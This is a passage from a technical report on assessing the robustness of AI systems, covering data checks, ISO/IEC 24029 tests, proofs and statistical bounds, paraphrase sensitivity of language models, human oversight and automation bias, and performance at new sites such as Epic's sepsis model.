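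The software that prepares the data can matter as much as the data. A third file, FD002, has the compressor fault under six flight conditions. On this file, models trained on FD001 had an error of 17 cycles in the 2025 comparison but 72 in the work of da Costa and colleagues, who rescaled each file separately, partly to make the files differ more. The networks also differed, so the rescaling may not explain the whole gap. But a score for the raw files would be the same in both cases.

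Data checks generally take little effort and catch faults early, which is the usual argument for them. In a few minutes, an engineer could compare the faults in FD001 with those an airline's engines suffer and see that fan wear was missing before training a model. Exposing the same weakness by testing a model takes complete records from engines with fan wear. These are scarce because airlines take most engines out of service before they fail, as *Deep Domain Adaptation for Turbofan Engine Remaining Useful Life Prediction* points out. The group behind ETSI's report has also built an open-source tool that scores a dataset on all 18 metrics, according to Markovic.

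Some of the checks are expensive, though. ETSI found that checking accuracy requires true values or known physical limits for comparison, and that checking timeliness requires system logs from outside the dataset. Checking labels takes experts' time. An assessor with a small budget would do well to start with coverage, missing values and duplicates.

A bad data score is more informative than a good one, whatever weight a rating gives to the score. If half the known faults are absent from the records, engineers have a strong reason to collect more records before they train a model, but they still have to test the model even if the data passes every check.

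## Robustness of the model: tests, proofs and statistical bounds

Assessors can test a trained model on altered inputs and count the mistakes, prove mathematically that no input within a defined range changes its output, or run random trials and calculate an upper bound on how often it fails. A proof supports a stronger claim than a test, but usually for far fewer inputs.

The main international reference for these methods is the ISO/IEC 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 is a technical report that gives an overview (ISO/IEC, 2021). Part 2 is a full standard on proofs (ISO/IEC, 2023). Part 3 is the draft on statistical testing whose definitions came up earlier. In *Review of EU and international standards*, Mavroyiannos, Gurov and colleagues (2026) collected 886 standards for an EU-funded project on AI in safety-critical equipment and selected Parts 1 and 2 for in-depth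 analysis.

Part 1 describes a cycle in which testers state their goals and metrics, plan and run the tests, analyse and interpret the results, and decide whether the system has met the goals. If it hasn't, they return to an earlier step, where they may change the metrics. Changing them is reasonable while engineers are still building the system, but a supplier could also keep changing them until the system passed. The draft of Part 3 makes this harder by requiring thresholds to be set first.

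### Tests on corrupted and attacked images

Common corruptions are the kinds of damage that inputs suffer in ordinary use, such as blur in a photograph or a missing counter in a network record. The best-known corruption test for image models is ImageNet-C, a damaged version of the labelled photographs in the ImageNet collection. It has 19 types of noise, blur, weather and digital distortion at five levels of severity, as *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) explains, so there are 95 altered copies of each photograph. The usual score, which *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing* (2025) also uses, is the average accuracy over all of them:

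corruption accuracy = (A₁ + A₂ + … + A₉₅) / 95,

where each A is the share of photographs that the model gets right after one type of corruption at one severity. Like any average, this score can hide one very bad result, such as a failure on fog.

A fixed test also tends to get easier as models improve. *LAION-C* (2025) reports that image models now average around 60% or more on ImageNet-C but do much worse on a new set of distortions, where the differences between models are larger. A good ImageNet-C score may therefore show only that a model copes with distortions developers have known about for years. Models can still handle mild, familiar changes poorly. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, tested six large image models from OpenAI and Meta on nine kinds of everyday change, including JPEG compression and brightness adjustments,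 and found them generally not robust.

The models in that study turn each image into a list of numbers for other programs to use. Liu and colleagues measured how far the numbers moved when the image changed, and found that this could predict the other programs' loss of accuracy. The measurement doesn't require knowing the right answers, so a similar one might suit the fault detector in the packet core, whose engineers have no list of past faults.

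An adversarial test looks for the most damaging small change instead of applying a random one. The tester sets a limit on the size of the change, and a program then searches within that limit for a version of each image that the model gets wrong. Two formulas are common for summarising the results:

accuracy retained = accuracy under attack / accuracy before attack

attack success rate = inputs right before the attack and wrong after it / inputs right before the attack

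*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) gives results for four image models trained specifically to resist attacks. The test used 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The attack could change each colour value by at most 4 steps on a scale from 0 to 255, a change that is hard for a person to see. The last two columns below follow from the formulas.

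| Model | Accuracy before attack | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy retained | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 42.2% | 59% | 41% |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.7% | 49.7% | 67% | 33% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 60.1% | 76% | 24% |
| Swin-L | 79.7% | 62.3% | 78% | 22% |

Swin-L, for example, got 797 photographs right before the attack and 623 after it, so the attack succeeded on 174 of 797, or 22%. The draft of Part 3 instead suggests measuring the share of all inputs that the model gets wrong under attack. For Swin-L that is 38%, because it includes the photographs that the model got wrong even before the attack. A supplier could truthfully describe the same test as a success rate of 22%, an error rate of 38% or a drop of 17 percentage points, so a rating scheme has to specify the formula.

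A robustness rating has to specify the attack used. ResNet-101's accuracy was 46.5% under a weaker search method and 42.2% under a stronger one, and a future method may lower it further. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper limit on how well the model would do against the best possible attacker. The margin of error depends on the number of test images. With 1,000 photographs, it is about 3 percentage points for each accuracy figure, so Swin-L's 2-point lead over ConvNeXt-L may be due to chance.

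Resistance to tiny changes in colour is also a narrow property. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 images on which two of four attack-resistant models disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two models' answers. Each of the four models agreed with people about half the time, but the design more or less guarantees that average, because two models that disagree can't both match a person's choice. The fairer test is of 17 other attack-resistant models that were not used to make the images. They agreed with people 67% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81% of the time. Even a model that withstands the standard attack may therefore classify unusual images differently from the people who rely on it.

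IEEE 3129-2023, published in June 2023, covers both corruption and attack (IEEE, 2023). It specifies tests for image recognition, indicators for reporting the results, and a framework for assessing robustness under various settings. It applies to image recognition *services*, so the tests cover whatever a customer would use, including any software that shrinks or compresses a photograph before the model receives it.

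A companion standard from 2024, IEEE 3168, covers services that process language. It distinguishes common corruptions, which are accidental, such as missing, extra or repeated characters and words, from attacks, which deliberately alter characters, words or sentences. IEEE intends the standard for developers, providers and users, who can run the evaluation before or after launch.

### Rewording questions for a language model

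People seldom phrase a question exactly as a benchmark does, so rewording is probably the most common perturbation language models encounter. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured its effect on 13 models. They took questions from four public benchmarks, two on facts and two on mathematics, and had a language model reword each question several times. They discarded rewordings that shared too many words with the original, then those that failed either of two checks that the meaning was the same, one by a language model and one by a separate program that tests whether two sentences imply each other. They also turned off the randomness in the models' answers, so that any change came from the wording.

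These are the results for GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models in the study:

| Benchmark | Right on the original wording | Right on most wordings | Original result differs from the most common one | Results vary between wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (facts) | 38.3% | 38.4% | 13.9% | 29.7% |
| TruthfulQA (facts) | 76.3% | 75.1% | 9.1% | 21.0% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 94.0% | 93.6% | 3.1% | 15.1% |
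| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 94.4% | 90.9% | 4.9% | 7.7% |

On SimpleQA, the result ("correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted") changed for about one question in seven, but the gains and losses almost cancelled out, so accuracy hardly moved. In the most extreme case, a small model called Qwen-3 1.7B had exactly the same accuracy on TruthfulQA with both wordings, although the result changed for 23% of the questions. By the formula above, it retained 100% of its accuracy. The formula works for attacks because an attack only turns right answers into wrong ones. Rewording can also turn wrong answers into right ones, so a tester has to count how many results changed.

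Some of this instability may come from rewordings that changed a question's meaning. Human reviewers of about 1,250 question pairs agreed with the automatic checks in 92 to 98% of cases. With several rewordings per question, even a small share of bad ones could account for part of the 15% on GSM8K. But Faghih and colleagues reached the same conclusions with stricter checks, so bad rewordings are unlikely to be the main cause.

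They also propose a stricter score, the share of questions that a model gets right in every wording. This requirement is close to the "for every c" in a robustness claim, and models scored well below their ordinary accuracy on it. Larger models, and models that reasoned at length before answering, were more consistent across wordings but still affected by them.

The wording of test questions matters less to a buyer who only wants to know which of two models is better. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that the ranking of models stayed largely the same on reworded questions even though their accuracy shifted. But the size of the shift can matter for an acceptance criterion. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), the accuracy of the small model Qwen2.5-7B on 300 easy science questions fell from 90% to 84%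 when the questions were paraphrased, enough to fail an 85% threshold that it would have passed with the original wording.

Newer models may give more consistent answers. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) reports average consistency scores of 0.93 to 0.97 out of 1 for those models on 15 questions about bird flu, with five rewordings of each question and 30 runs of each prompt. These scores measure how similar the answers are in meaning, so a model that was consistently wrong would also score highly. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) found no reliable shift in the behaviour of four models across 262 reworded decision problems, but notes that other rewordings might have an effect. That result is also an average, so it could hide changes that cancel out, as they did on SimpleQA.

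### Proofs

A tester can try only some of the possible altered inputs, but a proof can cover every input within a range the tester defines. Part 2 of the ISO/IEC series describes a method in which the tester writes the network as a mathematical function, states the requirement as a formula, and runs a program that tries to determine whether the formula is true. The program returns a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result.

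A typical requirement is that small changes never alter the model's decision. If x is the original input and e is the largest permitted change, the requirement is

decision(x′) = decision(x) for every x′ in which no value differs from x by more than e.

Suppose a very small model has two inputs, a and b. It calculates

y = 2a − b + 1

and approves if y is at least 1.5. At a = b = 1 the result is 2, so the model approves. To find out whether it still approves when each input can be off by e = 0.1, the tester calculates the lowest and highest possible values of y. Both inputs can lie anywhere between 0.9 and 1.1. The result is lowest when a is small and b is large, and highest the other way round:

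lowest y = 2(0.9) − 1.1 + 1 = 1.7

highest y = 2(1.1) − 0.9 + 1 = 2.3

The whole range is above 1.5, so the model approves every input within 0.1 of the original. The tester has proved this for infinitely many inputs with two calculations.

With e = 0.2, the inputs lie between 0.8 and 1.2:

lowest y = 2(0.8) − 1.2 + 1 = 1.4

highest y = 2(1.2) − 0.8 + 1 = 2.6

The lowest value is below 1.5, so the model fails the requirement, and a = 0.8 with b = 1.2 is a counterexample. If each input can change by up to e, the lowest value is 2 − 3e, so the model meets the requirement for changes of up to 1/6, or about 0.167, in each input.

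These bounds are exact because the model is a single formula in which each input appears once. A neural network passes its inputs through many layers of formulas, and the simple method does not account for how the intermediate values depend on each other. For example, suppose one layer calculates p = a + b and q = a − b, and the next calculates p − q. If a and b are between 0.9 and 1.1, then p is between 1.8 and 2.2 and q is between −0.2 and 0.2, so the method gives a range of 1.6 to 2.4 for p − q. But p − q equals 2b, which is between 1.8 and 2.2. The calculated range is twice as wide as the true one because the method combines the lowest p with the highest q, which cannot occur together.

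If the pass mark were 1.7, the model would pass, but the calculation would be inconclusive. The excess width can build up from layer to layer, and in a deep network the bounds may become so loose that they allow every possible decision.

More exact methods avoid loose bounds but take far more computing. Many networks contain units that output zero when their input is negative and pass it on unchanged when it is positive. If a unit's input could be either positive or negative, an exact method may have to consider both cases. With 30 such units there are over a billion combinations, and each extra unit doubles the number. Good solvers can rule out most combinations early, but this isn't guaranteed, and large networks have millions of units.

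Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, are even harder to prove robust. They use self-attention, which processes each part of the input with weights that depend on all the other parts. Many quantities then vary together, so there are more dependencies that a proof method can lose track of. ISO/IEC calls the self-attention layers the most challenging part of proving that a transformer is robust.

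Most proofs are also local, meaning that they apply only to inputs close to one particular input. A tester might prove that a model recognises one photograph of a car at every rotation within 5 degrees, but would need a new proof for the next photograph. For the detector in the packet core, the tester might prove that errors of up to 1% in all 205 counters would not trigger an alert, but only for one of the day's 288 readings. A counter that arrives empty would fall outside the 1% range and need a separate proof.

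A global proof covers every valid input, so the tester has to define which inputs are valid. ISO/IEC gives aircraft collision avoidance as an example where this is possible, because each input has a physical meaning. Defining which combinations of pixels count as a valid photograph is much harder.

Proofs have two further limits. First, if the model gets the original input wrong, a proof that its decision never changes only guarantees that it stays wrong. Second, a proof applies only to the network that the tester analysed. Engineers often move a network to hardware that calculates with fewer digits, and the draft of Part 3 warns that this can affect robustness. They would then have to repeat the analysis or at least run new tests.

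### Statistical bounds

The draft of Part 3 covers ordinary tests as well as methods for estimating how likely a network is to fail. Its procedure follows the life of the system:

1. Before development, the organisation documents where it intends to use the network, which perturbations the network should withstand and what thresholds apply. If it can't set a threshold yet, it does so during development.
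2. During development, it describes the data and adds thresholds for any new risks it discovers.
3. It tests the finished network on data that are, as far as practical, independent of the training data. It examines each perturbation separately where possible, then tests meaningful combinations.
4. If it installs the network on different hardware, it checks that the thresholds still hold.
5. In use, it regularly collects new data and applies the same thresholds, more often where the risk is higher.

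If a network keeps learning after launch, the organisation has to test each updated version on both the old data and the new, because adapting to this month's traffic could make the network worse at handling last month's.

Under the draft, testers can decide whether the network passes by measuring the drop in performance, the share of test cases that fail or the probability of a violation, and comparing the result with their threshold. The draft also includes two mathematical measures, one based on how well the data separate into classes and one on the curvature of the network's output, but recommends them only for comparing networks. ISO/IEC closed the vote on the draft on 28 April 2026, but the draft is still under development, so its requirements could change.

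The probability of a violation is the measure that can be bounded statistically. Suppose a tester draws 3,000 readings at random from a year of the detector's records, adds typical measurement noise to each and finds that no alert appears or disappears. The tester can then rule out a high failure rate, but not a low one, because 3,000 trials could easily miss a rare failure.

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound with 95% confidence is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

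(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

If a system completes 3,000 trials without a failure, its failure rate is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. If the rate were any higher, the tester would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures. For n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound is approximately 3/n. This gives 1% for 300 trials and one in a million for 3 million, so a bound ten times lower takes ten times as many trials. A single failure among the 3,000 would raise the bound to about 0.16%. At a rate of 0.1%, the detector would still fail about twice a week.

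The trials have to be independent. Taking 3,000 readings in a row would cover only about ten days, perhaps with no public holiday or equipment upgrade, and a problem in one reading would probably affect the next. *CORE-RL* (2026) applies the same kind of bound to software that learns to act by trial and error. Its method keeps the trials independent by resetting the simulator before each one and drawing new starting conditions and noise.

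The 95% confidence level also applies only to a single attempt. Suppose a supplier builds a series of versions, each with a true failure rate of 0.1%, and runs 3,000 fresh trials on each. Each version has about a 5% chance of showing no failures, so at least one of 14 versions is more likely than not to pass. An assessor should therefore ask how many versions the supplier tested.

The most important limitation is that the bound applies only to the distribution that the tester sampled, here a year of past readings with typical noise. If 1% of next year's readings came from a new kind of equipment and the detector failed on all of them, the failure rate would be at least 1%, ten times the bound, even though the bound was calculated correctly.

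*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) examines models that answer only when their stated confidence is above a threshold. The thresholds were chosen on one set of questions to keep the error rate below 20%, but on another set, five models exceeded that limit by between 1 and 31 percentage points. Because the results varied so much, a good result for one model would have been a poor guide to the others.

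If only one input in a billion makes the detector fail, 3,000 random trials will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who finds that input can send it repeatedly and make the detector fail every time. More random trials would barely help. The tester needs an adversarial search, which can find such inputs, or a proof, which can rule them out within a limited range.

### Which claims the evidence supports

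The evidence should match the wording of the robustness claim. These are claims that a tester could reasonably make from the examples above:

| Evidence | Claim it supports | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption test | The model keeps this accuracy on these kinds of damage | Damage of a new kind, or one bad result hidden by the average |
| Adversarial test | This attack, within this limit, succeeds on 22% of the images the model had right | A stronger attack or a larger change |
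| Proof | No change of up to 0.1 in either input alters this decision | Larger changes, other starting inputs and wrong original answers |
| Statistical bound | With 95% confidence, fewer than 0.1% of inputs like these cause a failure | A different mix of inputs, or an attacker |

For language models, tests remain the most practical option. Testers need a reliable way to decide whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing, and they have to repeat the tests whenever the supplier changes the model.

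Robustness is hard to prove for text because a sentence has no obvious equivalent of "within 0.1". Adding the word "not" can reverse its meaning. A tester could instead list acceptable substitutes for each word, but five choices for each of 20 words give about 95 trillion versions of the sentence. The verification program would have to bound the effect of all of them on a very large transformer.

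Some methods combine random sampling with a mathematical guarantee that covers every change of a limited kind. They can work on language models, but they take a lot of computation. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) used a million samples to certify each of 50 prompts, and a full set of experiments took about two weeks on eight powerful processors. The 99% confidence level applies to each prompt separately, so the chance that all 50 guarantees hold together could in principle be as low as 50%.

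Plain statistical bounds are easier to obtain, provided that the tester can say which prompts the model will receive. A company with a record of last month's customer questions could draw a random sample from it. A public chatbot has no such stable population of prompts, because people keep finding new uses for it. Small samples give imprecise results, and even fifty trials without a failure only put the failure rate below about 6%. *Lumos* (2025), which bounds a harder quantity that accounts for all the answers a model might generate, used 50 prompts in each of its privacy tests. For one model, the range averaged 39% to 90%, too wide to support much of a claim. When failures are rare, testers may need an enormous number of samples to show that the failure rate is above zero, as *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

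Robustness is harder to establish for agents because each action they take changes the situation for the next. Part 2 and the draft of Part 3 both address this with a property called reachability, which concerns whether an agent can get into a given set of states, such as a collision between aircraft. Proving that it can't requires a model of how the surroundings respond to each action. Engineers can write one for two aircraft, but hardly for an agent that reads email and browses the web. Sampling is also limited, because an agent with ten options at each of 20 steps has 10²⁰ possible sequences. The draft of Part 3 recommends statistical methods for reachability only when the space of outputs is small enough and the testers try enough sequences.

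Testers also have to count failures per task rather than per step. If an agent makes a serious mistake in 0.1% of its steps, and the mistakes are independent, about 10% of its 100-step tasks will contain one. To bound the failure rate per task, testers need to run thousands of separate tasks, each from a fresh start. They can do this in a simulator, but an agent that remembers earlier tasks or works on a live network can't easily be reset, and its success in a simulator may not carry over to real use.

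Suppose an operator connects the fault detector to an agent that can restart cells. Nobody could prove much about the agent, but engineers could put a short program between it and the network that blocks any command to restart more than five cells in an hour, and they could quite possibly prove that the program works as intended. The agent might still choose the wrong five cells, but the program would limit the damage even if someone were deliberately misleading the agent, as long as the agent had no other way to send commands.

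## Human oversight, integration and deployment

Even after a model passes its tests, how well it works depends on the people who act on its outputs, the software around it and the place where it runs. Much of the evidence on these factors comes from medicine, where researchers can often establish the right answer and compare it with the doctor's decision.

### How often people catch errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily and to discount information that contradicts it. Suppose a fault detector errs in 5% of stressed cases, meaning cases with missing counters, unusual traffic or some other disturbance. If operators catch 60% of the errors, the share of cases in which an error gets through is

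5% × (1 − 0.60) = 2%.

If a heavy workload cuts the catch rate to 30%, the share is

5% × (1 − 0.30) = 3.5%.

In 1,000 stressed cases, 35 errors would get through instead of 20, even though the model was the same. To get back to 20 by improving the model alone, engineers would have to cut its error rate from 5% to about 2.9%.

Measured rates at which people catch AI errors vary widely. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 programmers tasks to complete with an AI coding agent. In some tasks the agent's code had a silent defect, which passed the automatic checks but broke a requirement or failed in an unusual case. The programmers fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%), even though the instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions. The rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so a catch rate measured on easy errors could be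 much higher than the rate for hard ones.

The programmers seldom suspected that they had missed anything, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the failed tasks. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display of an agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. An assessor would therefore learn little by asking operators how well they were supervising a system.

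A visible failure seems to make people more careful, though perhaps not for long. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, programmers fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task in which the checks had failed, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but the pattern is worrying for detectors that work well for weeks at a time, because their users may become less careful.

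Doctors did better in a simulated intensive care ward. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) gave 38 physicians made-up AI recommendations for drug doses. The physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe ones, or 92% if requests for a senior opinion are included. These figures are probably high, because the unsafe doses were extreme and they had no time pressure. The physicians also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. If 5 recommendations in 100 were unsafe, physicians who behaved like this would stop about 4 of the 5, along with 28 of the 95 safe ones. A catch rate therefore needs to be reported with the share of correct outputs that people overturn, because an operator who rejected everything would have a perfect catch rate.

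The way a system presents its answers can affect whether people reject the wrong ones. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer questions about skin disease, first alone and then with an AI assistant that cited sources. The assistant raised their accuracy from 71% to 83%. But when a physician had been right and the assistant was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in only 31 of 48 cases. Physicians kept it in 8 of the 23 cases where they thought a citation supported the wrong answer, and in 23 of the 25 where they thought none did. Some physicians may have judged a citation supportive because the answer had already persuaded them, so the citations may not explain the whole difference.

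There is less evidence that workload could halve the catch rate, as in the calculation above. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in images, with and without AI advice. Time pressure did not make them abandon right answers for wrong advice more often, but it made the resulting errors larger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 people in which participants corrected fewer of an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. Workload probably matters, but an operator would have to measure the effect in its own control room.

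One way to do so is to record a person's first decision, the AI's output and the final decision, as *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends. The assessor can then count how often the AI's output led someone to change a right decision to a wrong one, and the reverse. If engineers see the detector's alerts before forming their own view, there is no first decision to record. The assessor can instead plant errors among the real outputs and count how many the engineers catch, in both quiet and busy weeks. With 50 planted errors, the margin of error around a 60% catch rate is about 14 percentage points, so the test can distinguish 60% from 30% but not from 50%.

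People can also affect the quality of a model's input. The thyroid review describes an experiment in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients with ultrasound. The AI's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the operator. Five patients is a very small sample, but a test on carefully chosen images would have missed this problem.

The amount of oversight a system needs is another useful measurement. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach a 76% reliability target, one needed human review of 39.2% of cases and the other 29.6%, presumably because the second system's doubtful cases were easier to pick out. A buyer who compared only accuracy would have missed this difference in review.

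### Loss of skill

People who rely on a system may become worse at working without it. This matters most when the system fails and they have to take over.

The best-known recent evidence is a 2025 study of colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises it. Four centres in Poland introduced AI that highlights possible growths on the screen, then used it in some examinations but not others. The researchers compared only the examinations without AI, 795 in the three months before the introduction and 648 in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations before the introduction and 22.4% after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

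The doctors in this study were switching between examinations with and without AI. The centres never withdrew the AI, although people often describe the study as showing what happens when doctors lose it. The study was observational, so a change in the patients could explain part of the fall. Zhou also points out that the researchers did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which could make a significant difference.

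A Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it and after it was removed. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven inexperienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% afterwards. The difference between their results before and after AI disappeared after adjustment for the patients and other factors.

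Pedersen and colleagues found no loss of skill, but their confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall of about 5 percentage points, nearly as large as the one in the Polish study. The two studies also counted different things. An operator can reasonably treat loss of skill as a risk to test for. For example, engineers could work one shift a month on recorded data without the detector's alerts, and the operator could track how many planted faults they find.

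### Failures between components

The British government framework *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* separates evaluation, which covers the model, from testing, which covers the whole system, including its data flows, connections and screens. In *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components*, Smith, Martinez and colleagues trace the usual path of data through such a system. Sensors or other systems produce the data, software processes it and passes it to the model, and the results are stored, then displayed on a screen or used to trigger an automatic action. Testers can examine each interface between these steps.

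An interface fails when its two sides interpret the same data differently, as with the counter that changed from failures per minute to failures per five minutes. A data pipeline can also deliver the wrong data in the right format. If a process stalls and keeps resending yesterday's readings, every value is plausible and the detector reports nothing unusual. Smith and colleagues note that someone can also subvert a system without altering its program, by changing a stored threshold or swapping the saved model file.

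When a system relies on a third-party model, the supplier's decisions can also affect its robustness. Suppose the operator uses an outside company's language model to turn alerts into short reports for engineers. If the company updates its model, the reports might start leaving out the cell's number, and the software that sorts the reports would stop working. The operator can detect such changes by sending the same 100 alerts to the model every day and comparing the reports.

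A shared dependency is something that several components need, such as a cloud data centre, a login service, a clock or a software library. It makes reliability figures hard to combine. Suppose the fault detector consists of a collection server, a data pipeline, the neural network and a link to the ticketing system, and each works 98% of the time. The system needs all four. If they fail independently, the share of time when it works is

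0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 ≈ 92%.

Each component is down for about a week a year, but the whole system is down for about four weeks.

Now suppose all four also depend on one login service. The effect depends on how someone arrived at the 98%. If engineers tested each component in a laboratory where the login service never failed, and the real service is down 2% of the time, the true figure for the system is lower:

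0.92 × 0.98 ≈ 90%.

If the 98% comes from live records, it already includes the login service's failures. The components then tend to fail together, so the system works more than 92% of the time. If the login service caused every failure, all four components would be down during the same 2% of the time, and the system would work for the other 98%.

A shared cause does far more damage to backups. The table compares the chain of four with an arrangement in which the operator runs two copies of a component and needs only one.

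| Shared cause of failure | Chain of four works | At least one of two copies works |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2% | 99.96% |
| Accounts for half of each component's downtime | 95.1% | 99.0% |
| Accounts for all of it | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| Comes on top of it, 2% of the time | 90.4% | 98.0% |

If the two copies fail independently, both would be down at the same time for about 3.5 hours a year, but this rises to about 88 hours if half of each copy's downtime has a shared cause. An assessor therefore needs a list of what each backup depends on as well as its reliability figure.

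Human oversight is a backup too, and it can fail for the same reasons as the model. A storm that damages masts could both produce the odd readings that confuse the detector and triple the engineers' workload. Multiplying the model's average error rate by the average share of errors that people miss would then understate the risk on the worst days.

### Fault injection, redundancy and fallback

Fault injection means causing faults on purpose to see how the system responds. The British framework recommends it, along with stress tests, for checking reliability. For the fault detector, a tester could work through these steps:

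1. Build a copy of the system and feed it recorded data until it behaves normally.
2. Write down the faults to inject and the required response to each, including a time limit.
3. Inject one fault at a time, such as a stopped server, readings that arrive ten minutes late, a changed unit or an outside model that doesn't answer.
4. Record whether the system detected the fault, how long that took and what it did next.
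5. Remove the fault and check that the system returns to normal.
6. Repeat with pairs of faults that could plausibly occur together.

Twenty faults make 190 pairs, so testers usually have to choose which pairs to test. Pairs with a shared dependency are a good place to start. The list should also include faults that leave the data looking normal, because these are harder to notice than a crash. A system that detects 27 of 30 injected faults scores 90%, but it might score 100% on an easier list, so comparing two products requires testing both with the same list.

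Redundancy means having more than one component that can do the same job. Running two copies of the neural network on different servers protects against a broken server but not against a wrong answer, because both copies make the same mistakes. Protecting against wrong answers requires a second component that works differently. An operator could apply a simple fixed limit to the most important counters alongside the network, and have engineers look at any case where the two give different results.

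A fallback mode is a reduced mode of operation that a system enters when it can no longer work normally. The detector might first switch to the fixed limits, then hand the readings to engineers, and finally stop and display a warning. AESIA advises that a high-risk system should be able to interrupt its operation in a controlled way when its robustness can't be adequately guaranteed. Stopping is safe for a detector that only advises people, but it may be dangerous for software that steers a vehicle or controls an insulin pump. Such software needs a fallback mode that keeps it operating.

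Fallback modes need separate tests of whether the system switches at the right moment and how well the fallback performs. To test the switch, the British framework suggests pushing a system outside its normal limits to see whether it hands over to a person. If the detector normally finds 45 of 50 planted faults and the fixed limits find 20, an outage would leave roughly 25 more of every 50 faults undetected. A person acting as the fallback needs recent practice at the task and enough time to handle the cases. At ten minutes per case, one engineer could handle about 48 cases in an eight-hour shift without a break.

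### Performance at new sites

A model can lose accuracy on its first day at a new site, before any drift occurs. A well-known case is a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, an American supplier of hospital records software, developed it, and hundreds of American hospitals used it. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published an independent test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*.

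Researchers measured the area under the curve for Epic's sepsis model, which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic's model got 0.63, substantially worse than the company had reported. It also failed to identify two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, according to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

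Epic disputed the study, but the two sides had defined sepsis differently. One of the researchers explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had used billing codes, which the researchers considered imprecise. Part of the gap in results therefore comes from the definition of sepsis rather than from the move between hospitals, which is a strong argument for specifying behaviour B in a robustness claim. Other Epic models have also performed worse in outside studies. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* covers five of the company's models and concludes that their results in outside studies varied widely and were lower than the company's own.

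In 2022, Epic released a second version of the sepsis model that hospitals can adjust to their own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems that had each made this adjustment, and also ran the first version in the background. The second version did better in all four, with an area under the curve of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first. Epic's own estimate, 0.83 to 0.86, was about right this time.

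The sites still differed in ways that one overall figure would hide:

| Health system | Area under the curve | Score needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The model scores each patient from 0 to 100. Michigan would have missed many more cases than intended if it had used Emory's alert threshold of 37, and Emory's staff would have faced many more false alarms with Michigan's threshold of 14. Even with the right local threshold, about seven in eight of the patients flagged at Michigan did not have sepsis, which makes it hard for staff to keep taking the alerts seriously.

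Wong and colleagues also followed Epic's advice to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if a standard blood count was not yet available. This removed 10% to 30% of sepsis cases from the results, depending on the site. A hospital that wants warnings in the first hour would need to test those early scores separately.

### Monitoring, rollback and recovery

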